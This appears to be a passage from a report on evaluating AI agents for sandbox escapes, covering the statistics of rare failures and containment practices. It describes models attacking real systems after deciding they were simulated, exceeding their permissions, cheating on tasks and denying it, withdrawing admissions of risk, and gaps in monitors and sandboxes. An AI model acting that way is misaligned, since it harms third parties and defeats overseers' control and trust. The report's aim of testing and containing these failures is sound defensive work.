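Some differences remain even then, because a test must not have real consequences. In the essay's example, a researcher tests a model on a grant proposal after submitting it, and the model may notice that the deadline has passed or find the confirmation email. A coding agent could notice that colleagues never reply, or that the bug it has to fix disappeared from the product months ago.

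Restricting information helps only if the same restriction applies in the test and in use. If the agent never has internet access in tests but has it at work, the agent can infer from the connection that the situation is real. The company's agent has no connection in either, so the argument is weaker for it than for an agent that can browse freely. The essay also considers adding deliberate flaws to real environments, so that flaws no longer indicate a test. It rejects this because developers can imitate only the flaws they have thought of, and can't safely corrupt information that the work depends on.

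Even if tests perfectly imitate real use, the AI could still misbehave at random with a small probability on every occasion, in tests and real use alike. If developers run N tests for each real use, the first misbehaviour falls in a test with probability N ÷ (N + 1). That is 50% with one test per real use, about 91% with ten, and about 1% with one test per hundred real uses.

Current models seem bad at taking an action at a chosen low rate. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for generating one, the model took the action at a rate above zero but below 1%. Without such help, it never took the action in 4,000 samples, and neither did any other model in the same settings.

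The 2026 incidents also count against one of the essay's assumptions, at least for the models involved. Two of Anthropic's models had access to the real internet, which is about as hard to fake as anything could be, and decided that it was fake. The incidents show that a model can be skilled enough to break into a company and still misjudge whether the company exists, though they don't refute an argument about more strategic systems.

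### Real systems taken for a simulation

To investigate this second error, Anthropic read the models' reasoning, showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of a model, interrupted recorded runs with questions, re-ran them with edited evidence, and examined the model's internal activity. The three incidents it studied closely involved different mistakes.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the package registry was real. Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence as a sign of a real system in only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% and ignored whether the system was real in the rest.

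The internal research model took the question more seriously, spending roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was in a sealed replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic re-ran the period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke.

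These comparisons show that each model could recognise the evidence and that something in the context changed how the model interpreted it, but they can't show what. The fresh copies had no task to finish and hadn't seen the prompt that said there was no internet access. Anthropic had also asked them directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model was busy with other things. A desire to finish the task, misplaced trust in the prompt and inattention could each explain part of the difference.

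When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions shortly after it committed to the package plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence had grown stronger. When it admitted a possible risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. The research model was more forthcoming. Every time Anthropic asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it conceded at least partly that it had.

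Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers it said the company it was attacking was real, but in 75% it said it had permission. It tended to assume the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

Such answers depend heavily on how someone asks. Mythos 5 ordinarily acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note the operators would not read. Opus 4.7 gave two contradictory answers about permission, the second in response to a pointed question. Neither shows how the model would have reasoned during the attack if nobody had interrupted it.

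Re-running the models with edited evidence avoids this problem, because it measures what a model does. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the package plan, Anthropic added signs that the systems were real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them. After Anthropic then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

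Opus 4.7 responded to other evidence. Signs that it lacked permission made a large difference. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, as one would expect of a model that already thought the company was real.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What reliably stopped the attack in re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | An explicit statement that the host was real |
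| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | A sentence placed in its own reasoning that said the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator that prohibited access |

These differences affect which repairs would work. Better evidence that a system is real might help a model like the research model, but would have done little for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 is the most worrying of the three because only certainty of real harm deterred it, and such certainty is rare in real work.

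One weakness of re-runs is that they start in the middle, with a long record of the model's own aggressive actions. Some of its later misbehaviour may come from continuing in the same direction. The edited evidence may also look out of place, and if the re-run lasts more than one turn, another model has to simulate the tools' responses.

Finally, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 had explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real, although the model's own text at that point contained no such doubt. In the research model, the tool found signs of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real, but no sign there of hidden doubts like those of Mythos 5.

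This is weak evidence of a gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it internally represented. The tool can produce false descriptions. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own and trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic also relied on other models to classify most of the outputs, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

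### What a false prompt does

The false statement about internet access in the prompts removed a safeguard, because a model that believes it is offline has reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 inferred that the company's website was a permitted target because it could reach the site from the exercise network. That inference would have been sensible if the prompt had been true.

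The same formula for odds shows how far a false prompt can mislead even an unbiased reader. Suppose that, after reading the prompt, a model puts the odds at 99 to 1 that any system it reaches is simulated. It then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds still favor a simulation by about 5 to 1, so a model that carried on because it believed it was in one would be making an honest mistake. After a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the system is real.

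Mythos 5 went on for more than 1,800 actions and met such evidence repeatedly, so the prompt can't excuse all of its reasoning. But nobody can say exactly how much it does excuse, and that spoils the measurement. The tester wants to know whether the model would attack a system it had good reason to think was real. If the prompt gives it a false reason to think otherwise, an attack may reflect either recklessness or trust in the tester. Anthropic spent weeks on re-runs to separate the two and only partly succeeded.

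False statements may also weaken later tests. Reports of these incidents are public and could enter the training data of future models, which may learn that a prompt's description of the network is unreliable. A true warning that the systems are real would then have less effect.

Testers can avoid this without telling the model whether the situation is an exercise, as long as everything they do tell it is true. They can easily check a statement about network access from inside the sandbox before the first run, and if they can't check it, they should leave it out of the prompt.

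### When the model is right about the simulation

In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, a model that says its surroundings are simulated is correct. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and could not remove it.

In every severely harmful run, the model believed that at least part of its situation was not real. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people it met were bots or actors. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they did harm less often when they had.

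The replication can't distinguish a model that judges its surroundings well from one that too readily concludes they are simulated, so its results may not carry over to real systems. The second kind of model will be dangerous on real systems, even though it will be right in every replication. During the original incident, Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although they were real. The optimistic interpretation is that these models are careful whenever something real is at stake. They may have recognized the test from clues such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model wrote them.

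Training may encourage the habit, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. The company suspects that its models lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and excused them on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In one case, where it was again right about being in a simulation, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card.

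For a test of controls, it therefore seems safer to count a harmful action as a failure whatever the model writes about its surroundings. Anthropic's audits now include such a measure, which records seriously harmful actions that a model takes after deciding that a possibly real situation is not real. Anthropic found Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm on this measure. The measure will sometimes penalise a model that judged correctly, but a sandbox has to contain the model whether or not its judgement is correct.

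## How many runs are needed and what a clean result shows

After deciding what counts as a failure, testers have to choose how many runs to do. If an agent fails in half of its runs, a dozen runs are enough to reveal it. The failures that matter most to a release decision are usually much rarer, and a test can easily end before one occurs.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company runs its new coding agent 300 times and the agent never escapes the sandbox. If the true rate of escape is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. With p at 1%, that is about 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one escape more than 95% of the time, so the company can put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For n runs, the limit is the value of p that solves

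(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A rate of 1% over 100,000 sessions would mean 1,000 escapes. The clean result can't rule out that many, though the true rate could be zero. To lower the limit to one expected escape in 100,000 sessions, the company would need 300,000 clean runs.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the company needed several tries to get it. Suppose the company repairs the sandbox after each failed set of 300 runs, but the model still escapes in 1% of runs. Each set has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so the chance of at least one clean set in ten is about 40%. The company should therefore report the failed sets along with the clean one.

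### The UK institute's figures, model by model

In AISI's July test, models took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. This pooled rate does not describe any one of the seven models, and it would have been higher if AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
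|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5–14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same underlying rate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The overlap between their intervals therefore doesn't show that the difference is due to chance.

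The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model as prone to overstepping as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time, so these runs are too few to show that any one of the five is less prone to overstepping.

### Runs that are not independent

The intervals are also too narrow, because later agents reused what one Mythos 5 agent had left behind. AISI describes the 19 unsanctioned actions as a few connected behaviours. Suppose, for illustration, that only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong would have done so without that material. Excluding the other six leaves 3 of 37 runs, or 8%, which is much closer to Sol's rate.

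Experiments confirm that one agent's misconduct can change what others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested about 20,000 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Having an AI reviewer reject a cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat rejected still cheated. A network of 256 such agents therefore provides much less evidence than 256 separate runs. Clean results from isolated agents also don't set an upper bound on the cheating rate among agents that can see each other's work.

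Runs can also depend on one another without any contact, if they share a fault in the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, for example, all began with the same set-up error. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, but only for a network with that error. Another hundred runs would have narrowed the range but shown nothing about a corrected network. A shared fault can also produce false reassurance. If a broken tool keeps an agent from reaching the weak point in a sandbox, 300 clean runs are no better evidence that the sandbox is secure than one clean run.

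Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of runs:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of runs in each group of related runs, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). In the company's test plan, each model does 150 tasks ten times, for 1,500 runs. If ρ is 0.3, these are equivalent to about 405 independent runs. The old model had no escapes, so the upper limit on its escape rate is about 0.7%, rather than the 0.2% that 1,500 independent runs would give. If ρ is 1, the 1,500 runs are equivalent to 150 independent runs, and the limit is 2%.

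The company can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no failures to check for clustering. Spreading its runs over many different tasks is better than repeating a few tasks many times. Anthropic faced the same limit on repeated sampling when it questioned Mythos 5 at recorded points in its attack. The model acknowledged possible harm slightly less often right after dangerous actions than after others (13% versus 17%). Anthropic noted that more answers from the same points would barely have improved the comparison's precision, because such answers are highly correlated.

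### Comparing an old model with a new one

A company replacing a model wants to know whether the new one fails more often than the old one, and this usually takes more runs than setting a limit on one model's rate. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the power). For failure rates p₁ and p₂, each model then needs about

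n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With rates of 1% and 3%, this is 7.85 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or about 765 runs per model.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 1% and 3% | about 765 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | about 7,800 |

The formula is approximate when failures are few, and it again assumes that the runs are independent. If each run cost $168, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 765 runs of each model would cost about $257,000. Most coding tasks are far cheaper, but few companies would pay for thousands of runs that each last a day.

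Smaller tests often end with a report of "no significant difference", and a new model can pass on that basis even if it fails three times as often as the earlier one. With 100 runs per model and true failure rates of 1% and 3%, the tester should expect about one failure from the earlier model and three from the new one, which is too few to tell whether the rates differ.

Testers need fewer runs if they make failures more common. In the hypothetical company's results, the old model escaped in 4 of 100 runs when told to get out, and the new one escaped in 35. A hundred runs per model is ample to detect a gap that large. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked in 29.2% of the simulations, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. At a rate that high, a moderate number of runs was probably enough to see a difference.

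### Rates depend on effort

A failure rate also depends on how long the agent could work and how much effort it could use. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, so if AISI had stopped each run at 15 hours, it would have reported a success rate of at most about 50% instead of 100%.

The time limit also affects which failures a tester sees. During its real attack, Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package within its first 70 actions but didn't publish it until around action 1,400 of 1,881. Had the limit been 1,000 actions, the model would already have spent hundreds of them trying to open accounts for the upload. A tester who counted attempts would have recorded a failure, while one who counted only completed harm would have recorded a clean run.

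Short tests can make long sessions look safer than they are. If 300 one-hour runs are all clean, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 1% per hour. If the risk is the same in every hour, the escape rate for a 24-hour session could still be as high as about 21%, because 1 − 0.99^24 is about 0.21. It could be higher still if the risk grows during the session.

Agents with a larger reasoning budget may also find more ways to fail, and the prompt matters at least as much. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach, but it often did so in AISI's simulations. Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed. More runs of OpenAI's test would have given a more precise estimate of the failure rate in that scenario, but they would not have uncovered the behaviour AISI found in another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain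 Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out such independent findings, which appeared in the system card.

A published rate is hard to use without the run length, the reasoning budget, the tools, the prompt and the safeguards in force. A company comparing two models should also test the new one with the largest reasoning budget it expects to allow in practice.

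### Severity

A count of failures doesn't show how much harm each one does. Suppose two models each run 10,000 sessions. Model A makes 100 errors that cost $500 each to repair, while model B makes one error that destroys $10 million worth of data. A fails 100 times as often, but B's single failure costs 200 times as much as all of A's combined. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) therefore includes the severity of the harm in what a safety test should measure. It also cautions that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

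Severe failures are usually a small share of the total, so a test may produce many failures and still reveal little about the worst ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the shares are only a rough guide. The collection also doesn't record how many sessions went well, so it can't provide a failure rate.

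If 3.4% of an agent's failures are severe, a test with 12 failures in 300 runs has about a 66% chance of containing no severe one. In that case, the company would know the overall failure rate fairly well, at around 4%, but by the rule of three, severe failures could still occur in up to 1% of runs. It should report severe failures separately, with their own upper limit. Severity ratings should also reflect what an action could have caused, as AISI's assessment of each unsanctioned action did.

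### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a tester can't do 300,000 runs, they can try to forecast the failure rate from near misses, which a simple count ignores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates how likely the model is to fail on each prompt in a test set, even when that probability is tiny. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extends the trend to the number expected in real use.

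Suppose the worst prompt among ten has a failure probability of 0.001%, the worst among a hundred 0.01%, and the worst among a thousand 0.1%. On a chart with logarithmic scales, these points lie on a straight line. If the line continues, the worst prompt among 100,000 will produce a failure 10% of the time. The tester can therefore use a thousand prompts to predict a serious risk, possibly without seeing any failures.

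The forecast depends on the trend continuing. Jones and colleagues hoped that past queries would represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggested adding checks of fit and uncertainty estimates to the method. A year later, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that the forecasts can be much too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, all eleven language models in the study were more likely to begin a response with an offensive word than the method had forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look safe to release.

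The same paper proposes training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In two small test settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against the risk did. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the technique works on the largest agents.

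*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which makes rare failures more common during the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. If a modified model fails in 10% of samples, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce each of those failing outputs, the original's failure rate is about 0.01%. The paper also used such estimates to forecast risk on new queries. It split 7,725 queries into a test set of 30% and a remainder that stood in for real use, and the forecasts were reliable. However, the queries were 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each, and both sets came from this one collection, so the experiment did not test forecasts for new kinds of requests.

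These methods suit single replies better than long agent runs. Estimating an agent's probability of failure on one task may take many runs, and importance sampling needs a defined probability for everything that happens during a run. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) identifies the need for an explicit, reproducible distribution over inputs as a main difficulty even for text. The forecasts could help the company decide which tasks to test its coding agent on more heavily, but they would be a poor substitute for runs in the actual sandbox.

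### Finding failures in millions of transcripts

The arithmetic so far assumes that testers notice every failure. But they can't read all of hundreds of thousands of long transcripts, so some failures go undetected. Asking the models doesn't reliably reveal these failures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models AISI caught cheating would not admit it when asked.

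A clean result is weaker evidence if reviewers miss some failures. If they detect a share d of failures, n clean runs put the true failure rate below about 3/(n × d). With 300 runs and a reviewer that catches 60% of failures, the limit is 1.7%, compared with 1% if the reviewer caught them all. The US standards agency NIST used a tool to search old test transcripts for cheating. People checked every reported case, but the tool may have missed others, so NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool.

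A review can also miss failures by leaving out runs, no matter how carefully the rest are read. In July, Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which runs had reached real systems. The company wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, so the review did not include them. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

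Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and helper agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

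Finding all four incidents again is a useful but small check. By the logic of the rule of three, four detections out of four are compatible with a search that finds only 47% of such incidents. The searchers also knew about these four beforehand, and an unfamiliar kind of incident may be harder to find.

Anthropic could read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag, but this would do little to rule out a handful of missed incidents. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the upper limit on the rate of missed incidents would be one in a thousand, which still allows about 472,000 of them. Planting artificial incidents in the collection and counting how many the search finds would be more informative. A few hundred varied examples would give a decent estimate of d, the fraction of incidents the search finds, provided they resemble the incidents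 that nobody has found yet.

False alarms limit how sensitive a search can be. If the second review wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read 9,200 false alarms. A tester who raises the threshold for flagging to avoid this work will probably miss more real failures.

The choice of denominator can change a rate even more than missed cases do. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. These rates are compatible because their denominators include different kinds of runs. AISI gave every agent an open connection and a hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of those runs probably gave Claude little reason to use it. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts would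 be even less informative, because a huge number of them offered no opportunity for such an incident.

A tester should divide the number of runs in which the model tried to get past an obstacle by the number in which it met one. To forecast how many incidents a year of use will bring, the tester also needs to know how often the model will meet obstacles. Suppose the company's agents run 50,000 sessions a year and meet an obstacle in 200 of them. A new model that tries to get past 10% of obstacles will make 20 attempts, which is 0.04% of all sessions. The company should publish both percentages, because the smaller one alone would hide how often the model tries to get past the obstacles it meets.

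### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Public comparisons of models can look more precise than they are. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test scores each of 20 models by averaging, across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which the model cheated.

| Model | Average cheating rate |
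|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, presumably at the usual 95% level. The test can clearly separate models at the top of the table from those at the bottom, but models ranked close together may well be in the wrong order.

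An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and no cheating in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would then face 25 times the published average rate. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so a company can check whether the cheating is concentrated in this way.

The definition of cheating covers tampering with a grader, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example from Faisal, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it. That run is relevant to a company worried about its controls, but a run with a trivial shortcut counts equally towards the average.

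Other tests of cheating give different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Training may also have taught models to do well on tests of this kind without making them behave better elsewhere. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the alignment benchmarks companies report. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping its test items private. It also pays for its public tests itself, although it sells private evaluations to developers.

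For a release decision, a high cheating rate is more informative than a low one. An agent that cheats in half its runs on ordinary tasks will probably test its user's controls often, and a company would need a good reason to give it wide permissions. A low rate suggests fewer attempts, but Gray Swan doesn't measure whether an attempt would get through a particular company's sandbox.

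## Keeping outside organisations out of reach of the test

Measuring a rare failure takes thousands of runs, and each run without safeguards gives an agent another chance to reach an outside organisation's systems. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, which it also follows internally. The list covers most, but not all, of what a careful tester would do before and during a run.

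### Sealing the environment

By default, Anthropic runs cyber evaluations in a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API, through which the harness sends text to the model and receives its replies. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and passes commands in and results out, the sandbox doesn't need even that connection. A sealed sandbox would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI, where agents needed only an open connection. But testers have to load every tool and software package in advance, so an agent that thinks of using another tool can't download it, although a real attacker could.

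Anthropic also tells its partners to keep the API's access keys outside the environment. A small program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent never sees it. An agent that found the key might be able to start more copies of the model that the harness and its monitor don't cover. The agents at OpenAI built their message board with a shared login that the company had given them for installing software, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw. Keeping keys outside takes little effort, but the program that holds them must also be secured.

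Partners must verify the isolation when they build the environment and again before every evaluation. A script inside the sandbox can try to reach a range of outside addresses, and the evaluation starts only if every attempt fails. This check takes minutes and would have revealed the open connection at Irregular. It would not have helped OpenAI, whose agents had no direct connection and got out through a package server they were allowed to use. Testers therefore also have to list every service the agent can reach and find out what each of those services can reach.

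OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines. It has also added controls meant to keep a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These measures take far more work than a script. OpenAI reported that its security work after the breach, together with a pause in training, took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research.

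Testers also have to seal runs off from each other. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes US government guidance for testers to search their environments for anything that lets an agent persist after its run or communicate without permission. In both the OpenAI and the AISI cases, later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The simplest protection is to start each run from a clean copy and share nothing between runs, though this makes runs slower and uses more storage.

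All of these controls fail if someone forgets to turn them on. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Xbow, a company whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission, once forgot to switch on its guardrails for a lab test. The agent got into a system, took credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and cloud accounts. Anthropic is building controls that would keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its standard ones. Safe settings should be the default, so that a tester has to remove them deliberately.

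### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

If the test environment's seal fails, the agent should find nothing outside that matches its target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that one of the firm's fictional companies shared a name with a real website. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to an existing business or site, but the check missed this little-known domain. In one run, a model also strayed to a different site with a somewhat similar name. Irregular now thinks testers should repeat the check before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the test is built.

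A safer method is to use names and addresses that no outsider can own. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as .test and .example, and blocks of IP addresses for private networks and documentation. If a request to one of these leaks out of the sandbox, it should not reach another organisation, though a private address may still belong to a machine on the tester's own network.

These names are less realistic, because a company whose website ends in .test is obviously fictional, and this may lead the model to treat the task as an exercise. A tester who needs a more ordinary name can register one for a few dollars a year, so that a stray attack hits the tester's own site. But neither method would have helped in the run where the model switched to a similar name.

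### Tasks with a known solution

Anthropic's partners must also confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, which removes one source of pressure to look for answers elsewhere. The most direct way to confirm this is for a person to solve the challenge once by the intended route. A script then repeats those steps before each run to catch a target that has gone offline or a password that has changed. AISI found that some of its July prompts made a solvable task look impossible, and it has since added its own checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route.

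This rule could exclude the hardest tests, because a task at the limit of what models can do may have no known solution. The builders of the Zero Energy network, for instance, planted no way in, so they could have certified it as solvable only by finding one themselves. But the agents on that network had no internet access, which suggests a reasonable exception that would let testers use a task of unknown difficulty, or one broken on purpose, only in the most tightly sealed environment available.

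### A supervised attempt to escape

Before the evaluation, the tester has the model attack its own sandbox. In Anthropic's version, the model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. The trial uses the model that is about to be tested because a weaker one might miss a flaw that the new one will find. This trial is the main way to avoid repeating the failure at OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox without discovering the flaws that its agents later used.

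The second sandbox is there because an agent with permission to escape may not stop where the tester intended. In a test Anthropic reported in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview left its sandbox as asked, then went beyond its instructions. According to Johnson, the US agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls, but that testers use AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

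Anthropic recommends a long trial, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose the evaluation will have 5,000 runs and the agent will try to leave the sandbox unprompted in 2% of them, or 100 runs. If 30 trial attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the success rate of each attempt, so the evaluation could still produce ten escapes. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is about 1%, or one escape. If agents will share a server in the evaluation, they should share it in the trial too.

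Outside testers may not have enough time for the trial. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days. Irregular typically has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours. An evaluator can't finish 300 day-long escape attempts in that time unless it runs them in parallel, so the developer probably has to do most of this work before it hands over the model.

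A successful trial also produces a transcript that shows how to leave the sandbox. Testers should close the gap it reveals before the evaluation begins, and keep the transcript away from later agents and out of training data.

### Instructions about the scope

Under Anthropic's practices, every prompt names the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. The limits have to be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open, which is when the agent most needs guidance, the instruction still applies but the claim is false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had received such a false claim in all four of the company's incidents.

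Besides a list of targets, the prompt needs a rule for every other system, for example that it is out of bounds and that an agent which finds one should stop and report it. Irregular says that its prompt gave the name of the fictional company and the internal addresses where the model would find it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain, although nothing in its instructions told it to.

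Writing down the scope takes almost no effort, but it changes what the test measures. If the instructions explicitly ban internet use, the test shows whether the model obeys the ban, but not how it behaves when nobody thought to include one, as is usual in ordinary work. A tester who wants to study that behaviour can leave the ban out, provided that the environment makes out-of-scope actions harmless. Even an explicit ban doesn't prevent a model from breaking it, and the agents in OpenAI's evaluation ignored their instructions.

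The prompt should also offer a permitted way to give up, such as a command that ends the task without penalty, because some agents kept going when they had no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is working on the same problem in training, with graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The practices that Anthropic published for its partners don't include a way to give up, even though its own replays produced some of the best evidence for one.

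An exit may lead a model to abandon tasks it could have solved, which would make the test understate its capability. The tester can estimate this effect on tasks with known solutions. If a model solves 60% of them without the exit and 50% with it, the exit lowers the measured success rate by ten percentage points, and the tester should report both figures.

### Live monitoring that knows the scope

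Monitoring a cyber evaluation is difficult because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers also flag the permitted attacks. It also found that the real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic therefore requires a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

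Live monitoring addresses a failure that AISI and OpenAI shared. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on 28 July. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on the evaluations that led to the breach. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors detect such behaviour.

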